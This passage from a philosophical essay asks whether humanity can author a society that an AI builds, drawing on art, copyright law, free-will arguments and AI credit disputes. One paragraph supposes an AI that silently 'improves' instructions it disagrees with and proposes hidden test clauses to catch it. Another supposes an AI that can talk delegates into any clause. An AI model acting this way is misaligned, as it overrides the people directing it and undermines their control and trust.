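Here k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this one became decisive. If a motion passes by six votes to five, k is zero and each supporter is fully responsible. If it passes by eleven to none, five votes would have to change first, so each supporter's responsibility is a sixth. If it passes by 3.6 billion votes to 2.4 billion, each supporter's responsibility is one in 600 million, which is unlikely to persuade the sceptic.

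A better reply is that authorship isn't a fixed quantity that voters divide among themselves. If it were, six billion voters with a six-billionth each would have the same total as a human dictator who decides everything, and no one who values collective self-authorship believes that a dictatorship contains as much of it as a democracy. Voting is more like singing in a choir. When a choir grows from 200 singers to 400, each of them still sings the piece, even though nobody could hear the difference if one stopped. The sceptic can fairly answer that a choir has rehearsals and a shared score, and that people find it much harder to feel part of something with billions of others.

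People may want something other than influence from a vote. Suppose the AI reads every letter it receives and changes its plans whenever a letter gives it a good reason. A farmer writes to say that the river floods where the AI means to build a road, and it moves the road. She has had more effect on public affairs than she would have had in a lifetime of voting. Anyone who wants influence should therefore prefer writing letters to voting, at least if they often know things that the AI doesn't. Those who would still rather vote are already choosing less influence, so the sceptic's point that a single vote has little effect is no reason for them to change their minds.

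The loss might also fall on the people as a group, which used to decide everything and now decides nothing, however little each member decided. If Korsgaard is right that everything good is good for someone, then either a people can count as someone or the loss must be a loss for particular citizens. In the second case, the sceptic will ask whose lives are noticeably worse.

If influence is all that matters, as the sceptic claims, a vote is worth much more in a small election than in a large one. In a town meeting where 200 other people vote by coin toss, one vote has more than a 5 per cent chance of deciding the result, over 5,000 times its chance in the world election. The world's decision would affect more people, but that is a reason to want it made well, which the AI does. The sceptic should therefore mind an AI that runs the town hall far more than one that runs the world's shipping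 lanes.

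## Authorship when others carry out the work

A town that votes for a bridge leaves engineers to design it and labourers to pour the concrete. People in the built world must have carried out most of their common decisions this way, since a parliament doesn't do the work it votes for. If they still count as the authors of their society, perhaps people could also be the authors of a society that an AI puts together for them. That depends on how much an author can leave to others, a question artists and architects have had to work out in practice.

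### Who does what

When a family asks for a house with four bedrooms and plenty of light, the architect decides where the walls and windows go, and the builders decide the many details her drawings don't show.

From 1968 the American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings and let other people draw them. In one set, from 1971, he called for fifty points scattered at random but evenly over a wall, with a straight line joining every pair. LeWitt didn't decide where any of the 1,225 lines went. He accepted that each draughtsman would understand a plan differently. People have continued to make his drawings since he died in 2007.

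Peter Paul Rubens often painted a small oil sketch, had assistants enlarge it, and retouched the result himself. When he offered some pictures to an English diplomat in 1618, he explained which were entirely his own work and which his pupils had begun. He also mentioned that Frans Snyders had painted the eagle in one of them.

A film director supervises hundreds of people but may not control the final version. After test audiences disliked Ridley Scott's version of *Blade Runner*, the film's backers added a narration and a happier ending before releasing it in 1982.

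Masons began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, and their successors gave up in the sixteenth century, leaving a crane on top of an unfinished tower. Builders resumed work in 1842 and finished in 1880, guided by a medieval drawing of the west front that had resurfaced a few decades earlier.

| | Conception | Detail | Supervision | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Architect, from the family's brief | Architect and builders | Architect and site manager | The family |
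| Wall drawing | LeWitt | Draughtsmen, within his rules | LeWitt or his assistants, if anyone | LeWitt while he lived |
| Workshop painting | Rubens | Rubens, pupils and specialists | Rubens | Rubens, then the buyer |
| Film | Writer and director | The whole crew | Director | Often the studio |
| Cathedral | Medieval masons | Masons and architects of both periods | Whoever was in charge at the time | Church and state in the nineteenth century |

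The people we would normally call the authors all appear under conception, and some of them appear almost nowhere else.

### Ordering a masterpiece

Suppose a duke orders "a masterpiece" from a painter. The picture was his idea, he visits the studio every day, and he can refuse to accept it. But he isn't its author, because he decided nothing about what it would be like.

An author's plan evidently has to be fairly definite, but the amount of detail is a poor guide to who the author is. A hospital's board might give its architect 300 pages on the number of beds, the width of the doors and the temperature of the wards, and still be only a client. LeWitt is the artist even though his instructions for the fifty points take up a few lines.

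Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, compares several accounts of authorship that might explain this. On all of them, an author is someone with the right sort of intention, which plays the right part in producing the work. On an account based on the philosopher Paisley Livingston's, an author intends to make a work of some kind with certain artistically relevant properties, such as beauty or the expression of an attitude. The intention must also make her at least partly responsible, in the end, for the work. A technician who prints an artist's etching has intentions, but they only stand in for the artist's. Even if the technician comes to share the artist's whole plan for the print, the artist still directs the process.

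According to an account based on Christy Mag Uidhir's work, authors must intend the features that make something a film or a comic, for example. Trogdon thinks this requirement is too strong. Part of what makes something a comic is that it isn't a fragment of a slightly longer comic, and hardly any artists think about that. If authors had to intend every such feature, most artworks would have no author.

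A looser version of Mag Uidhir's idea still helps with the hospital. The board decided what the building had to do, and the architect decided what would distinguish it from other buildings that did the same things. If the board also worked out how doctors, nurses and patients would share decisions on the wards, it could well be the author of the hospital as an institution, though not of the building. So we have to ask what someone is supposed to be the author of. A society consists largely of institutions, so a people that decides how its courts reach verdicts is more of an author of its society than one that only specifies how many courtrooms it wants.

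LeWitt also differed from the duke, who left everything open because he had no view about it. LeWitt chose to let other people place the points, and could have complained if they had drawn only half the lines.

### Control, rejection and reasons

Close supervision doesn't seem necessary for authorship, since LeWitt's wall drawings are still his when other people draw them after his death. A good plan can settle in advance much of what an overseer would decide, but few plans can settle all of it. The Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the competition for the Sydney Opera House in 1957 with drawings of a roof that nobody knew how to build. The designers didn't settle on a solution until 1961, when they decided to shape all the shells as parts of a single sphere's surface so that builders could assemble them from repeated pieces. Utzon left in 1966, and other architects redesigned much of the interior.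 He is the author of the roof but much less clearly of the concert hall, so someone can author some parts of a thing and not others.

The power to reject the result is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorship. *Blade Runner*'s backers used this power, but few people would call them its authors. According to his ancient biographers, the dying Virgil wanted his friends to burn the *Aeneid*, but the emperor Augustus overruled him. If so, Virgil remained the poem's author after losing the power to reject it.

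Perhaps a person is the author of a result when their reasons explain it. If we ask why the house has a window on the stairs, the builder will refer us to the architect, who wanted morning light there. This explains why the builder is not the author, but it needs a qualification. Suppose the duke's painter has studied his taste for twenty years and chooses every colour because the duke will like it. The duke's preferences then explain every detail of the picture, but the painter still made all the decisions. An author has to make the decisions, which the brother did not do when his sister filled in his ballot exactly as he would have done.

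An author doesn't need a reason for every feature of a work. Nobody had a reason for the position of LeWitt's thirty-first point. It is enough if the author decided the most important features for her own reasons, and the people doing the work followed those decisions because she had made them.

### Works that may have no author

When many people make something together, we also need to know which of them are its authors. Livingston says that collaborators are joint authors if they collectively intend to make a work with certain properties. He relies on Michael Bratman's theory of collective intention, on which each collaborator must also have that intention individually. In *We Did It*, Bacharach and Tollefsen (2010) instead use Margaret Gilbert's theory to separate coauthors from mere contributors. For Gilbert, people who intend something together are jointly committed to acting as a single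 agent would, even if none of them has the same intention individually. In Trogdon's version of their account, coauthors need only share an intention to make the work by a particular procedure, and needn't agree on how it will turn out.

Some works may fail both tests. American comic studios of the 1940s used assembly lines, in which one person wrote a story and others pencilled, inked, lettered and coloured it. Trogdon's example is "The Ski-Trail Murder" from 1948, which fits a romance, a western and an FBI drug raid into three and a half pages. Quite possibly nobody intended the finished story to have any particular artistic properties. The James Bond spoof *Casino Royale* (1967) had twelve screenwriters and seven directors, who were told not to talk to one another. Its producer said he had lost control of it. Trogdon argues that the film may have no author if the directors were just trying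 to fulfil their contracts.

The history of the built world looks like the making of *Casino Royale*, because nobody intended the result as a whole. The people who set up the first courts had no idea that their descendants would cure malaria, and many of them would have hated the society that resulted. By Livingston's standard, the built world may therefore have no author, even though having authors was supposed to make it better than the given world.

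An objector could reply that people authored the parts, such as a treaty or a vaccine, and that this is enough. Collective self-authorship as defined at the start doesn't require anyone to have planned the whole. The objector could also adopt the procedural account, since citizens can commit themselves to settling questions by argument and votes without knowing where this will lead. Like Lovett and Zuehl's account of joint authorship, the procedural account suits a single country better than humanity. It is also hard to apply to collaborators who never lived at the same time. Cologne's nineteenth-century builders could commit themselves to the medieval plan, but the medieval masons were dead and couldn't commit themselves to anything in return. Still, we credit people with works that others finished after they died, even when the others added a good deal, as Bacharach and Tollefsen (2015)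 note in *You Complete Me*.

Alternatively, the group itself might be the author, rather than its members. *LaBeouf, Rönkkö & Turner, Digital Remix, and Group Authorship* defends this view of some online video remixes, on the grounds that the groups that made them can think. A parliament might also qualify, but it is much harder to believe that humanity has had thoughts of its own for three centuries.

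Whichever reply the objector chooses must also apply to commissioned worlds. A people that spent ten years writing a specification for an AI would at least have intended the main features of its society together, which the builders never did. On a strict account of authorship, the commissioned world therefore more clearly has an author than the built one. Anyone who still prefers the built world must value something looser than authorship in the artistic sense, such as taking part in a history that nobody directs.

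### What copyright law says about prompts

American copyright law has had to set rules on these questions. In 1884 the Supreme Court decided that a photographer could be the author of a portrait produced by a camera, because he had posed the sitter and chosen the costume and lighting. Using a machine therefore does not by itself rule out authorship. But in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the systems then available, prompts alone do not make the user the author of what an AI produces.

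The Office drew on cases about human helpers. In one, a charity conceived a sculpture and commissioned an artist to make it, and the two disputed who the author was. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author because he had sketched the design and carried it out, and an appeals court said that even detailed suggestions would not make the charity a joint author. In another case, a man who asked a printer to rescale and reletter a collection of maps was the author, because his directions were so exact that the printer only had to follow them. Someone who delegates work remains its author only if the other person's part is "rote or mechanical".

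To show how far AI is from this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system filled in the cat's breed and pose, left out the detailed wood the prompt requested, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had told the Office that a user should count as the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the picture to reflect her conception. The Office accepted that better technology might one day give users enough control, but added that systems that improve users' prompts could leave them with less.

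A strict version of this rule would weaken LeWitt's claim to be the author of the drawing, since placing fifty points is not mechanical copying. One could say that he was the author of the instructions and that each draughtsman was at least a joint author of the drawing. Most museums put only LeWitt's name on the work, so the art world apparently credits planners more readily than the law does.

Some people told the Office that a user becomes the author by accepting a result. The law professor Daniel Gervais answered that someone who goes to a gallery hoping for a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, doesn't become its author. Jason Allen's case is harder to dismiss. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he says he entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make it. He later edited the image. The Office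 was willing to register his additions, but he wanted to register the whole picture and sued.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a collector who rejects several attempts before accepting a painting. It argues that at each stage he could only take the whole image or try again, and that nothing suggests his earlier prompts affected how the program handled the last one. This is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but some arithmetic supports it. If every prompt gave Allen four images, he chose one from 2,496, which conveys about as much information as answering 11 yes-or-no questions. Suppose he had wanted forty independent features that his prompts couldn't control, each with an even chance of appearing. He would have needed about a trillion (2⁴⁰) images to expect one with all forty.

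With a program that let him change one feature and keep the rest, Allen would have needed at most forty corrections. Being able to reject each part separately gives a person far more control than being able to reject only the whole, which gives little. The Office says that models released since early 2025 allow some editing of this kind, and that Allen's case does not concern them.

The courts have said little about prompts. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), a federal appeals court considered a picture whose owner, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, had listed his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It did not say how much a human has to contribute, and it refused to consider whether Thaler himself was the author because he had raised this too late. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim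 for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without giving reasons. Allen's suit raises the question of how much human contribution is enough. *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (Romano Law, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still asking a federal court to overturn the refusal.

### Why the law can't settle the value of authorship

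These rulings decide who can own the right to stop others from copying a work. Millett explains that the law grants this right mainly to benefit the public, by encouraging people to produce new works, and that rewarding authors is secondary. The argument that authors must be human rests partly on the Act's references to their widows, their signatures and the years after their deaths. That is a sensible way to read a statute, but it doesn't show whether a human's picture is worth more than an identical one made by a machine.

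The law also departs from ordinary ideas of authorship when that is useful. An employer can be "considered the author" of what its staff create, so a company may be the legal author of a song that none of its directors has heard. The law also disregards effort, which Bradford considers essential to achievement.

The law's treatment of ideas matters most for the two utopias. One good reason copyright doesn't protect ideas is that other people need to use them. If a client could own the idea of an elephant at sunset, no one else could paint one. That reason doesn't apply to trial by jury, because nobody is asking for exclusive rights to it. Although copyright wouldn't protect the idea that ordinary citizens should decide who goes to prison, that idea may contribute more to a society than all the detailed rules that carry it out.

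### Architects and clients of a future

Suppose that the people who commission a society from an AI have all agreed to do so. What they author depends on what they tell the AI.

| Instruction to the AI | Closest case | What people have settled |
|---|---|---|
| "Make us flourish." | The duke's masterpiece | Only that there should be a new society |
| "No malaria, no war and a home for everyone." | The hospital board | What the society must do for them |
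| "Show us a thousand societies and we will pick one." | The visitor to the gallery | Which of the AI's designs they prefer |
| "Juries decide every trial, towns own their land, and free speech comes before public order." | The architect | How some main institutions work and what happens when values conflict |
| "Parents and pupils in each town will write its school rules." | LeWitt | Who decides, with the rest left open on purpose |

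Only the last two instructions make people anything like architects, and only of the institutions those people mention. If they say nothing about prisons, the AI is the author of the prisons. But ranking free speech above public order may settle more questions than a hundred detailed clauses would, because the AI can apply the ranking to cases nobody foresaw.

All this assumes that the AI would have followed different instructions just as faithfully. A benevolent AI might follow only the clauses it agrees with and quietly improve the others, like an architect who uses her client's sketches only where they match her own plans. People could check for this by including a few harmless clauses that the AI thinks slightly worse than the alternatives, such as a tram line with one stop too many. If the AI leaves out the extra stop, people probably did not author the rest either.

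It also matters who writes the specification. Delegates who ask the AI to draft every clause and then sign the result are still clients, who have commissioned the specification as well as the society. If they question each clause, strike out some and rewrite others, they have a much better claim to authorship, for the same reason that editing a picture gives more control than asking for another one. But if the AI can talk them into any clause, their corrections are no better evidence of authorship than the gratitude of people whose values it had changed.

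A commissioned world lets us separate deciding from doing. Suppose people in two worlds argue over the same laws for equally long and choose them for the same reasons. In the built world they then carry out the laws themselves over many years, while in the commissioned world the AI does it overnight. A reader who thinks the two worlds are equally good cares about who decides. A reader who still prefers the built world wants people to do the work too, perhaps because of the achievement, and even a very detailed specification may not satisfy them. This comparison leaves aside any credit people deserve for making the AI.

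This comparison is imperfect because people often decide what they want while they are building it. Utzon hadn't settled the final shape of his roof when he won the competition, and a town may learn what it wants from a school only after a bad first year. People who receive a whole society overnight have to make all their choices before they can learn from any of them. A fairer comparison would have the AI deliver the society in stages, perhaps a few institutions a year, and let people revise the remaining plans as they go. They would then make nearly as many decisions as the builders did, while the AI still did all the building.

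## Whether people are the authors of what their AI builds

People who commission a society from an AI may deserve some credit for making the AI, whatever they told it to do. One could go further and deny that an AI's utopia is a gift at all, since people made the giver. Yudkowsky came close to this when he replied to Samantha Atkins that an AI's programmers and donors are human. The argument has three premises:

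1. People authored the AI.
2. The AI authored the world.
3. Whoever authors an author also authors that author's works.

If all three are true, people authored the world.

The third premise fails in ordinary politics. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 designed the United States Congress, and in 1916 Congress wrote the law that created the National Park Service. The delegates did not write that law, and most of them could not have imagined it.

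Sometimes credit does seem to pass through a machine to the people who made it. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, its engineers deserved credit for the win, although none of them could have found its moves. But they had chosen the goal and written the rules it searched by, and few people would call Deep Blue an author. It was their tool, so the second premise doesn't hold in this case. A utopia raises the same difficulty. If the AI is a tool, people may have authored the world directly, as a photographer authors a photograph. If the AI is an author in its own right, like Congress, then people haven't authored the world just by making the AI.

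### Foresight, independence and values

Suppose a team of engineers builds an AI to govern an island, and the AI writes an excellent school law. The law is the same in every version of the story, but the team's relation to the AI changes.

In one version, the engineers don't know what the law will contain. In another, they first run the AI in a simulation and read the whole law, then switch the AI on. This makes them responsible for letting the law take effect, and it would be fair to blame them if it were bad. But they didn't write the law, because they decided none of its contents and could only approve or reject it.

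The AI's independence can also vary. It might derive the law from rules the engineers wrote, much as a tax calculator works out a bill. Or it might still be running twenty years after the engineers die, having talked to thousands of pupils and teachers and abandoned half of its earlier views about schools. The engineers have a much weaker claim to the second AI's law, and the islanders who changed its views have a stronger one.

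Finally, suppose the engineers wanted the AI to prize obedience, but a mistake in training made it prize curiosity, and the law is good because it encourages curiosity. The engineers can hardly take credit for that. If they had instilled curiosity on purpose, they would deserve some credit for the AI's aims, as parents deserve some credit for raising a kind daughter. But they still wouldn't be the law's authors, just as the parents wouldn't be the founders of a hospital their daughter founded.

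The source of the AI's values probably matters most for collective self-authorship, because self-authorship includes choosing a direction. Specific values, like specific instructions, determine more of what the AI builds than vague ones do.

### A maker who plans everything

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a goddess, Diana, for an argument about free will. Her universe is deterministic, which means that its present state and the laws of nature fix everything that will ever happen. She knows both, so she can predict everything. Because she wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, inside a woman called Mary. She has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think carefully and then bring the event about.

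The first premise of Mele's zygote argument is that Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made him. The second is that his zygote doesn't differ from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe in any way that affects responsibility. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes a family of manipulation arguments with these two steps.

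In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer denies the first claim. He thinks that anyone with good general reasons to believe that determinism leaves room for responsibility should hold Ernie responsible too, because what his creators intended thirty years earlier is irrelevant. Other philosophers deny the second claim, arguing that Diana's plan sets Ernie apart from everyone else. Kristin Mickelson suggests that Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself. Nobody else did either, so on this explanation nobody has free will, whether or not the universe is deterministic.

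A benevolent AI could be in Ernie's place, with its makers in Diana's. If Fischer's reasoning extends to authorship, the AI can be the author of its utopia even if its makers planned every detail. If Mickelson's suggestion is right and authorship requires free will, neither the AI nor anyone in the built world is an author.

The zygote argument is about Ernie, so it leaves open what Diana has authored. Suppose she creates Ernie so that he will write a novel. She might have composed the novel herself and then worked out which zygote would grow up to write it word for word. In that case she is surely an author of it, perhaps alongside Ernie. But she might instead have read the novels that a million possible zygotes would write, and created the zygote whose novel she liked best. Her foresight is just as perfect in this second case, but she has only chosen the novel from a large set.

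So even a maker who foresees everything is the utopia's author only if they compose it first. An AI company that could compose a utopia would need its AI only to build it. No company has composed a society, and people imagine asking an AI for a utopia because they don't know how to design one themselves.

### Why makers might get the blame but not the credit

Real makers foresee much less than Diana. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, responsibility for what it does no longer falls in the usual way on whoever built or ran it. The maker can't predict what such a machine will do, so it would be wrong to hold the maker responsible. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. His argument relies on a common view, summarised by the Blog of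 the APA (2023), that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing.

Philosophers mostly discuss this gap in connection with accidents, but the same conditions apply to successes. If the makers couldn't have foreseen the utopia, they are no more responsible for it than they would have been for an equally unforeseeable disaster.

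People may have only a weak claim to authorship of what their AI builds if they could not predict what it would do. A man who shoots an arrow over a wall without looking is to blame if it hits a passer-by, because he was reckless, but he deserves no praise if it hits a target. Similarly, a company that releases a powerful AI it cannot predict might deserve blame if things go badly but very little credit if they go well.

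Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that using AI to write makes credit harder to earn without making blame any easier to avoid. Carelessness is enough for blame, whereas credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice, and AI reduces the effort and talent a task requires. Danaher, a co-author, quotes the central passage on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions.

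Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this on 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skimmed and then published a blog post full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin had written the post without AI, or produced it with either a standard language model or one trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows the change in the average rating compared with writing the post without AI. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the versions without AI.

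| | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, model trained on Robin's writing | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, model trained on Robin's writing | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

Robin got less credit in all three countries when using the standard model. Using it did not significantly reduce blame in any of them, and British participants blamed Robin more when Robin used either model. In every country and condition, Robin got more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, because they measured credit and blame on different scales.

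When Robin used the model trained on Robin's writing, the loss of credit was no longer statistically significant. It may not have been zero, and in China it was close to significant. But participants in Britain, America and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit when Robin used this model instead of the standard one. A Singaporean participant explained that the model drew on Robin's own work and was "not statistically derived from the masses".

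This remark surprisingly helps the case that an AI's utopia belongs to humanity. A standard model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people, so it is based on humanity's work rather than any one person's. If past writing earns Robin credit for what a model produces, perhaps it also earns humanity credit for what its AIs produce.

The experiment gives this idea only indirect support. Robin also decided what to publish and put it online, and humanity does nothing like that when an AI company switches on a new system. The participants judged one person's blog post, and nobody has asked them about a civilisation.

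### Four results and the people behind them

When AI produces something important, people argue over the credit, and their arguments show which contributions they think count. In the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, credit passed from a machine to its makers. Half the prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting the structures of existing ones with AlphaFold. Hassabis and Jumper did not work out those structures themselves. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories around the world had measured and put in a public archive since 1971. The people who measured them did not share the prize, and neither did most of the AlphaFold team, since Nobel rules allow at most three winners.

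The prize is only a partial precedent for the chain argument. Hassabis and Jumper knew exactly what they wanted from AlphaFold, because a protein's structure is a fact that experiments can check. People who build an AI to design a society have no such fact to aim at, and would be leaving the AI to decide what counts as success.

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory caused more trouble. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. OpenAI announced the proof in October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the company's AI-generated manuscripts as "raw research data" for outside experts to turn into understanding. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that a few mathematical physicists had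 already found suitable axioms, proved that simpler theories satisfied them, and made some progress on harder ones.

Five experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, checked a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the experts devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, complained that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". They also don't seem to have settled on who produced the proof. Their title credits OpenAI, while an earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues says a language model produced it.

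The earlier physicists did not build the AI, but they have a claim on this proof because it uses their ideas. They would have the same claim if a human stranger had written it. People could have the same kind of claim on parts of a gifted utopia. If its courts have juries, the people who developed juries long before computers would deserve credit for that part, even if the AI had come from another galaxy. An AI that learned from human history would probably borrow a great deal, so its utopia might contain many parts that people authored, even though the AI chose and combined them.

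A dispute in September over OpenAI's solution to another famous problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, was also about what people had contributed. OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on the same problem, using several AI models. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied their work had influenced its proof. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Buckmaster gave much of the credit for his own success to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and told colleagues that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

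Anthropic's dispute is about how much of the work people did. On 23 September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern looks somewhat like part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but nobody knows yet what it does. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic said people had supplied only the first prompt and the later laboratory work.

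Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding and that he had kept drafts in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the company suggested. As Recul points out, outsiders can't compare the two findings while Mestre's research is unpublished.

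Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems do grunt work well when experts direct them. If he is right about this case, people contributed more to the discovery than Anthropic claimed. But the extra credit would belong to a few biologists, and it would be odd for everyone else to claim a share because the biologists are human.

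### A few companies and several billion people

The first premise of the chain argument is that people authored the AI, and the conclusion is that people authored the world. "People" has to mean the same thing in both places. If it means the staff of an AI company, the conclusion is that a few thousand people authored a world for eight billion others. That world would still be a gift to nearly everyone, though it would come from a company instead of a machine.

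If "people" means humanity, it is doubtful that people author what their AI builds. Humanity's contribution was indispensable. If any one AI company had never existed, a rival would probably have built something similar before long, but without human writing the systems would have had nothing to learn from. Yet a woman who posted a recipe for lentil soup in 2009 didn't intend to help make an AI, and nobody asked her to. Everyone who shaped the English language contributed to *Middlemarch* in the same way, but only George Eliot is its author.

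Some of the people whose work AI systems depend on reject what those systems produce. After OpenAI released hundreds of files of mathematics on 6 October 2026, the Association for Human Mathematics responded that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM 2026). The association denied that the release advanced mathematics and called it a demonstration of power. The group doesn't speak for all mathematicians, and people can author something they later dislike. But its members clearly don't regard OpenAI's proofs as something mathematicians have done together.

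Humanity could have a better claim to authorship if it made an AI on purpose. Suppose countries built one jointly, spent ten years arguing in public about what it should value, and settled the question by vote. The first premise would then be much closer to the truth. People would also have chosen the direction of the world the AI went on to build, to the extent that its values determined that direction. But they would deserve most of the credit for arguing about those values, and they would deserve it just as much if they had given the same values to an AI that somebody else had made.

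### The same AI from somewhere else

Comparing two imaginary worlds can test whether making the AI matters in itself. In the first, people build an AI, and it creates a utopia and switches itself off. In the second, an exact duplicate of that AI arrives from another galaxy and does the same. By coincidence, the duplicate has the same values and even knows *Hamlet*. People in both worlds are equally sure that the AI is safe, and they give it no instructions.

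A reader may prefer the first world only because they admire people for building such a machine. We can correct for this by supposing that people in the second world build the same AI, just as the visitor finishes its work, and send it to help the inhabitants of another planet. In the first world, the visitor helps that planet instead. People now achieve the same thing in both worlds, and it does equal good. The only difference is whether people's own AI or the visitor created the utopia on Earth.

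If the preference disappears, it was admiration for a difficult and useful piece of work. If it survives, the reader must think that people can author a world by making the machine that builds it, even though they chose none of its laws. This seems hard to defend. It is rather like thinking that a town's bridge is better because the architect was born there. The townspeople might well be proud of it, but they did no more to design it than if she had come from abroad.

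Building an AI and supplying what it learns from can also come apart.

| | Learned from human culture | Learned from an alien library |
|---|---|---|
| Built by people | People supplied the machine and the ideas | People supplied only the machine |
| Built by aliens | People supplied only the ideas | People supplied nothing |

Suppose aliens pick up our broadcasts, copy our libraries and train an AI on nothing else, and the AI builds a utopia. Readers who think this utopia is almost as much ours as one built by a human company's AI care about where the ideas came from. They should give AI companies little of the credit, and should also want to know how much of the utopia people would recognise. Now suppose people build an AI but train it on an alien library. Readers who prefer this AI's utopia must think the engineering matters more than the source of the ideas, although the engineering has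 much less to do with what the society is like.

### Successors as humanity's achievement

Some people think making machine successors would be humanity's greatest achievement. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" in the title of his 1988 book. On this view, people needn't build the utopia themselves, just as parents needn't do their children's work.

Building a benevolent superintelligence would plausibly be an achievement on Bradford's account, since it would be extremely difficult and she allows for some luck. It is less clear that the makers would be competent in her sense, because they might understand very little of how the finished system reasons. A company that got a benevolent AI only because a training run happened to turn out well would be more like the man shooting over the wall. Even a fully competent team would have achieved only the AI, while the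 utopia would be the AI's achievement, if it was anyone's.

A defender of successors could reply that the AI is part of humanity rather than another agent. This is a better argument than the chain. The objector has to say that the girl born in the last century of the built world belongs with its builders, although she built nothing. If she belongs because she is their biological descendant, it is hard to see why descent should matter so much, and an adopted child would seem to be left out. If she belongs because she grew up with their books, arguments and jokes, an AI that learned from the same books has some claim to belong too.

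The objector could answer that sharing a culture also means living among its people and being answerable to them, as the girl is. But even if the AI does belong, the utopia may not be humanity's own work. Suppose a human inventor, born in Leeds and educated at public expense, became so capable that she designed the cures, wrote the constitution and ended the wars by herself in five years, while everyone else looked on. She would undoubtedly be one of us, but the rest of humanity would still have received the utopia from her. If an AI belongs to humanity as fully as she does, its utopia is human in the same sense as hers, but it is no more a collective achievement.
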